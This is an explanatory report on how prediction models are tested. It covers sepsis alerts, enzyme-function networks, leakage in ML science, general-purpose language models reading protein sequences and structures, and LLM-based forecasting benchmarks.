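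An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and that it can detect sepsis up to four hours before clinicians do. The company objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital and had set the alert threshold low, which produces more false alarms. Epic also said that customers could see the full formula.

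The study itself identified the 183 patients, who had sepsis, triggered an alert and did not receive antibiotics promptly. Flagging them is a real benefit, but the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, about 38 for each of these patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. Changing the threshold would not affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The point about local tuning is stronger. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to the next. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where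 sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

After one hospital started using the score, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% among patients who scored at least 5 and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. This was a comparison of two periods, so other improvements in care could explain some or all of the fall. Even so, a poor AUC does not prove that an alert is useless, since staff may pay more attention to sepsis once a hospital has a system for it.

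Hospitals had used the model for about three years before the Michigan results appeared. Epic shared accuracy figures with its customers on a website that outsiders could not use. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh credits the company with letting others run their models inside its records system. He argues that Epic's own models deserve more scrutiny because the company also controls that system.

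### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a large set of decision trees, trained on each hospital's own records, with sepsis identified by a standard clinical definition instead of billing codes. These changes address most of the Michigan team's criticisms.

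*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The research team included Singh and Andrew Wong from the first Michigan study. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same systems. Epic's own tests of the update had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the developer's figures. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

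The sepsis model still raises many false alarms, and the number varies by hospital. The researchers set each health system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Of 100 patients at Michigan, about four would develop sepsis, and the model would catch two or three of them while raising about 16 false alarms. Of 100 patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, about two would develop sepsis, and the model would catch one while raising about four false alarms. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

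Those figures leave out some of the most urgent cases. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model's scores in a patient's first hour are unreliable until then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also did not measure whether the alerts save lives.

In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organisations were using it. More than 100 were still using the original.

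### Predicting what enzymes do

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biochemists classify them by Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which have four parts, each more specific than the last. Two enzymes whose numbers differ only in the fourth part may carry out the same kind of reaction on different molecules. Researchers have tested only a small share of known proteins in the laboratory, so most functions listed in databases are computer predictions, usually based on a protein's resemblance to one already studied.

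In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained DeepECtransformer to predict EC numbers from amino acid sequences. They randomly split 22 million enzymes from the UniProt database into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. In their main comparison on test sequences, about 97% of the EC numbers the model assigned were correct, and it found about 95% of the correct EC numbers. When rare and common EC numbers counted equally, these figures fell to 85% and 79%.

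The team then used the system on 1,569 poorly understood proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, and it assigned EC numbers to 464 of them. To check the predictions, the researchers randomly chose three of the 464, one from each of three enzyme classes, and made them in the laboratory. All three carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube.

The test scores were a poor guide to the accuracy of these predictions. A random split can put close relatives of the same enzyme in both the training data and the test, so a high score may mostly show that the network recognises families from its training data. The *E. coli* proteins were poorly understood partly because they did not fit clearly into such families. The network was also trained only on enzymes, and some of the *E. coli* proteins were probably not enzymes. UniProt lists one of them, PerR, as a protein that controls genes, but DeepECtransformer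 classified it as an enzyme that modifies RNA.

### How a microbiologist found the errors

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied one of the three laboratory-tested proteins, YciO, more than a decade earlier. DeepECtransformer predicted that YciO had the same function as a related enzyme, TsaC. Thomas (2025) explains in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* why de Crécy-Lagard knew this was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC, even when it makes extra YciO. If YciO did the same job, the bacterium should survive without TsaC.

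The test-tube result was misleading because Kim and colleagues compared YciO's activity with a lower published figure for the equivalent enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions and found that TsaC was about 20,000 times faster. New enzymes often evolve when a cell duplicates a gene and one copy gradually takes on a different function. YciO probably retains a trace of its ancestor's activity, which test-tube experiments can detect even if the living cell doesn't use it.

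Of the predictions for the other two proteins tested in the laboratory, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted the one for YgfF and judged the one for YjdM uncertain. DeepECtransformer gave its highest score, 0.91, to the wrong prediction, compared with 0.63 for the accepted one and 0.61 for the uncertain one. Three cases are too few to measure calibration, but they show that a high score did not guarantee a correct prediction.

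Having found one error, the team checked 453 of the *E. coli* predictions individually against databases and published experiments.

| Result of the check | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt's entry | 27 | 6% |
| Correct, and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
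| Implausible repeats of the same function | 126 | 28% |

The preprint of July 2024 came before this final count, and Thomas quotes its figure of 135 for the functions already in UniProt.

Some of the wrong predictions were biologically implausible. DeepECtransformer predicted that the protein YjhQ makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It predicted that another protein, YrhB, has the same function as the enzyme QueD, but *E. coli* without a working QueD lacks that activity altogether, so YrhB cannot be supplying it. It also classified 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none of them resembles one and experiments had already shown that eight have other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the network detects no informative features in a sequence, it outputs labels that were common in its training data.

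They tested this idea by measuring how much each part of a sequence influenced the answer. A few residues, often the ones that carry out the reaction, strongly influenced correct predictions, while no part of the sequence had much influence on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had also looked inside the network and found that it focused on functionally important regions, but mainly in enzymes whose function was already known, so their finding was reasonable evidence only about familiar enzymes.

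The network was good at extending known functions to similar proteins, and Kim and colleagues confirmed in the laboratory that it had correctly reclassified an enzyme mislabelled in UniProt. But the claim that it had discovered new functions failed. Even if every uncertain prediction turns out to be right, no more than 45 of the 453 will be both new and correct.

### Correcting the record

*Nature Communications* published the original paper in November 2023. A preprint challenging it appeared less than eight months later, but no journal published the challenge until July 2025. According to Thomas's second-hand account in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026), de Crécy-Lagard had before then contacted the original researchers and the journal, assembled a team and received several rejections. The account does not give the editors' reasons for the rejections. By June 2025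 the original paper had about 22,000 views, and the preprint had received only a small fraction of that attention.

The delay matters because a wrong function can enter a database and become training data for the next model. Databases already contain many entries that need correction. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Karp, 2026) reports that experts who reviewed the proteins of ten microbes changed about a quarter of the descriptions. Many of the changes were only stylistic, but on average 13% of the proteins in each genome had new information about their function added.

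### Leakage across scientific fields

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have tracked similar problems across the sciences. The 2022 version of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* counts 329 affected papers, and the version published in the journal *Patterns* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counts 294. In a later article, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they put the total at about 650 and suspect that this is a vast underestimate. In many fields, researchers who look for leakage systematically find it in most of the studies they sample. Most of the affected fields are medical, but Kapoor and Narayanan strongly suspect that this is because medical researchers check one another's work more carefully.

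Leakage partly explains the failures of the sepsis and enzyme tools. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, and these reflected what doctors already thought. DeepECtransformer's supposed discoveries included 121 proteins whose EC numbers matched UniProt's, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version of UniProt that supplied its training data. Removing leakage would not have fixed Flu Trends, whose problems were chance matches between search terms and flu, and then a change in how people searched.

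Errors of this kind can go unnoticed for years, even in prominent work. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer that other researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage in 2023. The REFORMS checklist is meant to help researchers avoid such mistakes, but they fill it in themselves, and in all three cases here outsiders exposed the problem.

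### What independent scoring would have required

Entrants in CASP predict protein structures before the answers are public, and the National Hurricane Center scores every model against the same record and a simple baseline. None of the three tools went through a similar test before people began to rely on it.

For flu, this would have been cheap. The CDC's figures came out after Google's estimates, so every estimate was already a blind prediction. Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.486 for Flu Trends and 0.311 for the projection from old CDC data. With that projection as the baseline, the hurricane centre's formula gives Flu Trends a skill of

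100 × (0.311 − 0.486) / 0.311 = −56%.

Anyone who had published this number each season would have shown that Flu Trends was doing worse than a simple alternative.

Sepsis predictions are harder to score because people first have to agree on what counts as sepsis and when it began. An alert can also affect the outcome used to judge it, which a hurricane forecast cannot do. A doctor who sees an alert may order antibiotics and a blood culture, and the study of Epic's second version used those orders to identify suspected infections, so an alert can lead to the orders that make it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. A cleaner test would run a model without showing its alerts to staff. The hospitals did this with the original version after they had replaced it,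 but could not do it with both versions at once because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, a blind contest for predicting protein function, has run since 2010. It can score only predictions for proteins whose functions researchers establish after entries close. Most unknown proteins are not about to have their functions established, so someone has to check predictions about them by searching the literature or doing experiments. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues searched the literature for 453 predictions. Kim and colleagues had also run DeepECtransformer on 128 million protein sequences from other genomes, far more than experts could check one by one.

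## General-purpose models reading protein sequences

Kim and colleagues trained DeepECtransformer on millions of enzyme sequences, but it still assigned many proteins the wrong function. In November 2026, Xinming Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen reported in a blog post that two of Anthropic's general-purpose models could read protein sequences well, though most researchers had assumed such models would be no use for this. They cut protein sequences at chosen points and asked each model for the next amino acid. The proteins came from little-studied families of unknown function, so the models were unlikely to have read much about them.

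Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on real sequences than on shuffled ones, and roughly matched protein language models, which are networks trained on protein sequences. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) report in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* that Fable 5.2 was right 58.8% of the time on one set of questions and Opus 5.5 about 40%. Simple rules, such as repeating the last residue, get 7 to 10%. Tu and Chen found little or no such ability in the models they tried from other companies. The title of their post, "Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale", is a plausible explanation, but outsiders cannot check it.

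### Four tests and their controls

Mungall and Joachimiak, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tested whether general-purpose models could do the work of a database curator, who records what a protein's parts are and what they do. They gave amino acid sequences to Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and did not let them use tools.

One test concerned catalytic residues, the few amino acids that carry out an enzyme's reaction. A protein can lose one of these and keep the overall shape of an enzyme. Estimates of the share of such "pseudoenzymes" in enzyme families range from 5 to 15%, and a program that recognises only the family will label them as working enzymes. Mungall and Joachimiak took 20 active kinases, which are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and made two altered copies of each sequence, one without an aspartate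 needed for the reaction and one without a lysine that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. They also altered one active-site residue in each of 20 other enzymes, giving 60 altered sequences in total.

A model could do well on this test by labeling every altered sequence inactive. The researchers therefore made decoys, which have the same kind of substitution in the same protein but at a position with no known function. A model that bases its answers on the catalytic site should label the decoys active.

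In another test, the models had to find the domains in 60 proteins and name each domain's family in Pfam, a database of protein families. Fifteen of the proteins came from obscure families. The models also received a copy of each sequence with its residues shuffled, which should have no recognisable domains.

For the structure test, the researchers chose 30 entries that the Protein Data Bank had released since August 2026, hoping that these were not in the models' training data. For half of these entries, the archive held no earlier structure with a sequence at least 30% identical. One protein appeared four times in this half, which left 12 distinct proteins. The models labelled each residue as part of a helix, a strand or neither. They also listed 20 pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart in the chain that they predicted would lie within 8 Å of each other. The last test repeated Tu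 and Chen's experiment on a sample of their questions.

| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered catalytic position reported (of 60) | 57 | 47 | 47 | 21 |
| Correct domain family named (of 45 ordinary proteins) | 39 | 35 | 20 | 7 |
| Correct domain family named (of 15 obscure proteins) | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled sequences given a domain (of 60) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
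| Helix, strand or neither: accuracy on the 12 proteins | 76% | 73% | 69% | 54% |
| Long-range contacts: share correct on the 12 proteins | 37% | 19% | 28% | 8% |

### What the newer models could do

The three newer models called all 20 unaltered kinases active and none of the 20 that lacked the aspartate. The decoys make this result much more convincing for the two newer Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Both called all 58 decoys active, but of the 58 matching sequences with a catalytic residue replaced, Fable 5.2 called only 3 active and Opus 5.5 only 8. Opus 4.6 called 50 decoys and 45 catalytic mutants active, so it hardly distinguished between them, though it took this test only at a low reasoning setting. The researchers did not test Neon on the decoys, so their results don't rule out that it rejects any altered sequence.

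Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the test shows that the models detect when a catalytic residue is missing, but not whether their predictions of activity are correct.

The models also placed domains fairly precisely. The researchers scored each correctly named domain by dividing the number of residues shared by the predicted and reference domains by the number covered by either. If the database puts a domain at residues 11 to 110 and the model puts it at 21 to 120, they share 90 of 110 residues and the score is 0.82. The three newer models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Neon named far fewer domains than Fable 5.2 (28 against 70), but about the same share were correct. Opus 4.6 invented domains for five shuffled sequences at the low reasoning setting and 28 at the high one, while the number of ordinary proteins it identified correctly rose only from five to seven.

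Random guessing would get about 2% of the long-range contacts right, so even the 19% from Opus 5.5 is well above chance. For Fable 5.2, 37% means about seven correct pairs out of the roughly 19 usable ones it listed for a typical protein. Its accuracy varied widely between proteins. It got 18 of 19 pairs right for one kinase domain and none right for two other proteins, although it labelled helices and strands about equally well in all three. One of the two, NosH, is almost entirely helical, so labelling every residue as helix would have scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 did. Fable 5.2 also got the function of NosH wrong. It named the function correctly for five of the 12 proteins, Opus 5.5 for four and Neon for two, mostly in large, well-studied families.

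Fable 5.2 again predicted the next residue much more accurately in real sequences (41%) than in shuffled ones (12%), but less accurately than Tu and Chen had found on the same questions. Neon did no better on real sequences (9%) than on shuffled ones (10%), yet it had recognised most of the missing catalytic residues and predicted contacts better than Opus 5.5. Someone choosing a model for annotating proteins by Tu and Chen's test would probably have ruled Neon out. However, Neon took that test only at its low setting and might have done better at a higher one.

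### When the models disagreed with the database

For two enzymes, the three newer models all placed a catalytic residue somewhere other than where UniProt has it. In one of them, YrfG, UniProt lists the aspartate at position 9, and the models chose the one at position 16. Their agreement is weak evidence, since they may have learned from the same material, so Mungall and Joachimiak also aligned YrfG with 11 related proteins. Seven of these had a catalytic aspartate established by experiment, and all seven lined up with position 16. In two predicted structures, the aspartate at position 16 was within 3.3 Å of the magnesium ion, while the one at position 9 was more than 20 Å from both the ion and a catalytic lysine. UniProt's position, which was inferred from similar proteins, is probably wrong.

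The evidence is less clear for the other enzyme, ENV9. UniProt lists the serine at position 172 as catalytic, but the models selected its neighbour at 173. UniProt took its assignment from another protein, whose catalytic serine aligns with position 173. In the predicted structures, the serine at that position points towards another catalytic residue, while its neighbour points away. However, the two candidates are adjacent, and the assignment in the source protein depends on an interpretation of its crystal structure.

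The researchers replaced the residues that UniProt listed as catalytic, so they may have left the real catalytic residue intact in YrfG and ENV9. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each called three of the 20 altered non-kinase enzymes active, including these two, so two of each model's three apparent errors may be errors in the answer key.

Agreement with the database can be just as misleading. The researchers also gave the models 20 kinase-like proteins whose names in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review by hand, include the word "inactive". The three newer models called 18, 18 and 19 of them inactive. But in nearly all these answers, the name the model gave the protein already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase", so the models had mostly remembered the entry. A published experiment contradicts the names of at least two of the 20, the plant proteins RLK902 and RKL1, because their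 purified kinase domains attached phosphate to themselves. All four models called both proteins inactive.

The opposite happened with kin-32, a protein from the worm *C. elegans*. The newer models classified it as active based on the usual kinase features, all of which are present in its sequence. Swiss-Prot lists it as inactive because it showed no activity in an experiment with mouse cells. It may still be active in the worm, but neither the sequence nor that experiment can show whether it is.

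### Why the results are hard to interpret

The researchers did not know when each model's training ended, so the models may have been trained on information about the proteins that was published before their structures. Fable 5.2 correctly suggested that part of a plant protein called AtDUC1 removes ubiquitin, a small protein tag, from other proteins. The structure came out in August 2026 or later, but a preprint had described the protein's function in December 2025. At least eight of the 12 proteins also had sequences in public databases before their structures appeared. Asking the models whether they recognised a protein did not help establish whether they had seen it in training. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise four of the 12, more than any other model, but had the worst structure scores.

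Comparing models from different companies was also difficult because each company defines its own settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. In the structure test, Neon at "medium" used a median of about 17,900 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning, while Fable 5.2 at "high" used about 3,000 and Opus 5.5 at "high" about 1,300. The companies may count tokens differently, but a difference this large makes it unsafe to rank the models on these results.

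The researchers could not be sure exactly what the Claude models had received, because they sent their questions through a command-line tool that adds its own text. When they checked a day later, a one-sentence prompt sent with the original settings contained 5,851 tokens, and stricter settings reduced this to 573. One question to Fable 5.2 contained 97,813 tokens, most likely because the tool had attached descriptions of outside services connected to the account. When they repeated the catalytic test with the stricter settings, Fable 5.2 gave the same verdict on 99 of 100 sequences and Opus 5.5 on 96 of 100. They did not repeat the domain and structure tests for these two models, so extra context could still have affected those results. Someone who runs their own copy of AlphaFold 2, by contrast, can inspect the whole input.

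The models stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones. When the researchers removed the catalytic glutamate at position 318 of one enzyme, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 assigned its role to a neighbouring glutamate and called the enzyme active. Fable 5.2 had correctly identified position 318 in the unaltered sequence. In another case, Fable 5.2 correctly reported that a kinase had lost its catalytic lysine, but then argued that a different lysine nearby would take over. This happens in a real kinase, WNK1, so the argument is hard for a non-specialist to dismiss.

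Mungall and Joachimiak therefore recommend only limited use of these models. A curator could ask a model to flag proteins that seem to have lost a catalytic residue, then check the alignment, a predicted structure and the database entry before changing anything. The model's answer does not count as evidence by itself because it comes without a source.

### How general models compare with specialised ones

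Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold or any other specialised tool on their proteins. Their domain test used Pfam's automatic matches as the answer key, so it could not have shown a general model outperforming the standard software.

PG-LLM, a benchmark that Rohit Arora and colleagues last revised in August 2026, does make such a comparison. In each task, 13 general-purpose models ranked a list of a protein's variants, given its original sequence and a description of a laboratory experiment. They had no tools, alignments or structures. Of the 276 tasks, 217 came from an existing collection called ProteinGym and 59 from recently published studies. The best general-purpose model beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialist. This is stronger evidence than the catalytic test provides, because the benchmark compares each ranking with laboratory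 measurements.

General models also do well at answering written questions about proteins. *Trion-1* (2026) presents a model trained on text, protein sequences and protein structures. It answered 62.16% of 481 questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, answered 62.37%, a difference of one question. Opus 4.7 scored 14 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which scored 48.02%. But on the 26 questions about physical and structural properties, Opus 4.7 got only 11 right and Opus 4.6 got 19, so a laboratory that mainly asked such questions might have been better off with the older model.

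General models are very poor at writing out a complete protein structure. In November 2026, Liu, Shi and colleagues asked four of them for the coordinates of each residue's central carbon atom in 180 proteins of up to 300 residues (*Technical Report I*). They graded the answers by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more residues are close to their true positions. The models' averages on three test sets ranged from 0.147 to 0.224. A chain following a random path scored 0.138 to 0.149, and ESMFold, a specialised system that needs no alignment, scored 0.750 to 0.902.

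Opus 5.5, one of the four, scored about 0.2 even though it had predicted contacts well above chance in the other study. The two results are compatible because a list of contacts can be limited to a model's most confident predictions, while a structure needs a position for every residue, and all the positions have to fit together.

### Calpha: a language model that can fold proteins

Liu and colleagues built a system called Calpha to give a chat model this missing ability. It combines three existing networks. ESM2, a protein language model, turns each residue into a set of numbers that reflects its context in the sequence. Qwen3.5-9B, an open general-purpose model from Alibaba, takes these numbers as input along with the sequence and the user's request. Qwen answers questions about the protein in words, but when the user asks for a structure, it produces a special marker that starts SimpleFold,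 a structure-prediction network. SimpleFold receives information about the protein only through Qwen's internal state.

The team compared Calpha with a baseline in which ESM2 feeds SimpleFold directly, to find out whether sending the information through a chat model reduces accuracy. The table shows Calpha's average TM-score minus the baseline's.

| Chain length | FoldBench | CASP16 domains | PDB structures from early 2025 |
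|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 299 residues | +0.004 | −0.008 | 0.000 |
| 300 to 600 residues | −0.044 | −0.160 | −0.025 |

Calpha and the baseline showed no clear difference on the shorter chains. On the longer ones, Calpha was worse across all three sets, and it beat the baseline on only one of the 34 CASP16 domains. The cause is uncertain because the two systems also differed in how long they trained and which weights the training changed. Qwen had learned to pass on structural information from pieces of at most 256 residues, which may have contributed. Training the layer that connects Qwen to SimpleFold on pieces of up to 512 residues raised scores for the longer chains, but only by about 0.015.

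Calpha's overall averages were 0.808 on FoldBench, 0.635 on CASP16 and 0.900 on the PDB structures. Copying the most similar structure from the training data scored 0.844 on the PDB structures, which makes Calpha's 0.900 less impressive. OpenDDE, a specialist model that uses alignments, scored 0.938, 0.872 and 0.958 respectively, although its alignments used sequence databases with no cut-off date.

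Any part of Calpha could cause a bad structure, but its developers can swap parts to narrow down the cause, which customers of a closed chat model cannot do. In one experiment with a smaller version of SimpleFold, they used a Qwen model that had received no protein training and no ESM2 features. The average score was 0.347, almost exactly what the same network achieved from the amino acid letters alone. The average was 0.712 with the protein-trained Qwen and 0.789 with ESM2 connected directly.

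Protein training also made Qwen worse at other tasks. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. General text and reasoning problems made up a quarter of the language training. Reducing their share to 15% lowered accuracy by another five points and did not improve the structures. Anyone who specialises a general model this way therefore has to retest the abilities they meant to keep.

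The developers ultimately want the model to use what it reads and reasons about in words to improve its predictions. For example, a scientist might tell it that a protein is bound to a drug and get the protein's bound shape. They have not yet tested this. So far, routing the prediction through a language model has not made it more accurate.

### Scoring answers against a structure

Two copies of a Claude model graded the function predictions in Mungall and Joachimiak's structure test without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed on 32 of 36 grades, but no human graded the predictions, and two of the three models that wrote them were also Claude models. For questions about a protein's shape, a program can grade the answers instead.

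*ProtStructQA* (Mandiga, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 382,200 questions built on this principle from AlphaFold predictions for 10,000 human, mouse, chicken and fruit fly proteins. Each question comes from a short hidden program. One asks for the distance between the central carbon atoms of residues 207 and 220 in one human protein, and running its program on the predicted coordinates gives 16.25 Å. A distance counts as correct if it is within 0.5 Å or 5% of the right answer, whichever is larger, so 17.0 Å would pass here but 17.5 Å would fail. Yes-or-no answers must match exactly, and a list of residues must overlap almost completely with the correct list.

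A model might guess well from the wording alone, for example if most questions of one kind have the answer "yes". The benchmark therefore includes near-copies of questions in which a changed residue number or threshold produces a different answer. Mandiga and colleagues tested small open models from the Qwen3 family and found that accuracy changed little on these near-copies but varied much more with model size. Asking the model to plan in words before answering raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version from 69.6% to 81.6% on the main questions, but lowered that of the 1.7-billion version from 28.4% to 26.5%. The smaller models often failed to produce an answer that the program could read, and they did better when they could look up measurements with tools.

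This kind of scoring tests whether a model can extract a fact from a structure, regardless of whether the structure is right. If AlphaFold has put residue 220 in the wrong place, an answer of 16.25 Å still counts as correct.

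## Language models forecasting world events

Protein and weather models learn from huge collections of similar cases. Many questions about politics, economics and science have no such collection. In early 2026, for example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March, an event with no earlier examples on which to train a specialised network. Until recently, anyone who wanted a probability for such a question had to ask experts, average the guesses of a crowd or look up the price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. General-purpose language models can now estimate these probabilities too. In recent tests, the best systems built on them have been about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

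### From question to probability

Metaculus holds tournaments for forecasting programs, known as bots, and enters some simple ones of its own. Each of these Metaculus bots searches for recent news, then gives a language model the question, some background, the exact rules for settling the answer, a summary of the news and today's date. In the prompt, Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes. Metaculus also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model writes its probability last. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

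Companies have built more elaborate versions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from Cassi AI that generates smaller questions, searches for evidence on them, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model uses their reasoning to set the final probability. Such a product is task-specific by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition because it takes in a question and returns a probability, but a general-purpose model usually does the reasoning.

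The choice of model matters a good deal. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. Switching between search services made no clear difference. The procedure around the model has also become more important. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Even so, Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chat models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

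The wording of a prompt can affect forecasting accuracy as much as the choice of model. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models' forecasts with two prompts, using the same news articles for both. One prompt asked directly for a probability. The other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss the question. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model with the direct prompt, but its error rose by almost half with the script.

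### Accuracy and calibration

Lu measured that error with the Brier score, the standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts. For *N* questions it is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' and Polymarket's probabilities from the day before the 2026 US Senate elections. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Polymarket is a prediction market. A Democrat won each of the three races below.

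| Race | Superforecasters | Squared error | Polymarket | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Average (Brier score) | | 0.093 | | 0.152 |

Good Judgment chose these races because the two sets of forecasts differed on them, and a few questions can easily make one forecaster look far better than another. Over all 16 races it scored, the gap was much smaller, at 0.086 against 0.101. These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the result was still uncertain.

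Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by answering 70%, and a worse 0.30 by answering 100%. The score therefore rewards calibration, but calibration alone does not guarantee a good score. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions ended in Yes. A bot that answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, because it would have given likely and unlikely events the same probability.

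According to Lu, models of the GPT-3 generation had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for giving every question a 50% probability, because they favoured very high and very low probabilities. Lu tested 12 newer models on Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. All but GPT-4o mini beat 0.25, and o3 did best with 0.135 (lower is better). The newer models still did significantly worse than the experts whom Metaculus had paid to answer some of the same questions.

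*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in August, reports that poor calibration remains common. Longer reasoning can worsen calibration, even though more reasoning improved accuracy in Metaculus's paired tests. Training can improve calibration if the reward accounts for it. Rewarding a model only for being right does not penalize overconfidence, but in one study the survey cites, adding the Brier score to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration. Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to correct its probabilities.

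### Leakage and live tests

Testing a forecaster on past events is quick, but the answers can leak in through the evidence or the model itself. Suppose a researcher in 2026 tests a bot on a question about the 2024 US election. The bot might retrieve an October 2024 article that the publisher later updated with the result. Xu and colleagues call this feature leakage. Even if the bot doesn't search, the model's training data may have included the result. They call this parametric leakage.

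Lu took precautions against both. The questions opened after the models' stated training cut-off dates, and the search service excluded articles published after a question closed. For 130 of the 464 questions, Lu also saved the articles on the day the question opened, so the models could not see later edits. The models did about as well on these as on the other questions, which suggests that edited articles did not help them much.

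A live test is a blind test on events that have not happened yet, so neither the evidence nor the training data can contain the answers. The organisers have to wait weeks or months for results, and nobody can repeat the test exactly because the web has changed in the meantime. Bots searching the live web can pick up stale or fabricated pages. A live test also doesn't stop bots from copying other people's forecasts, which has complicated the debate over ForecastBench.

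### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live benchmark with 500 questions per round. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict.

In 2024, superforecasters beat the general public's median forecast, which in turn beat every language model on the benchmark. A year later, the public median had fallen to 22nd place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked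 above them on market questions, but its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs, as was that of the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute considers these results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

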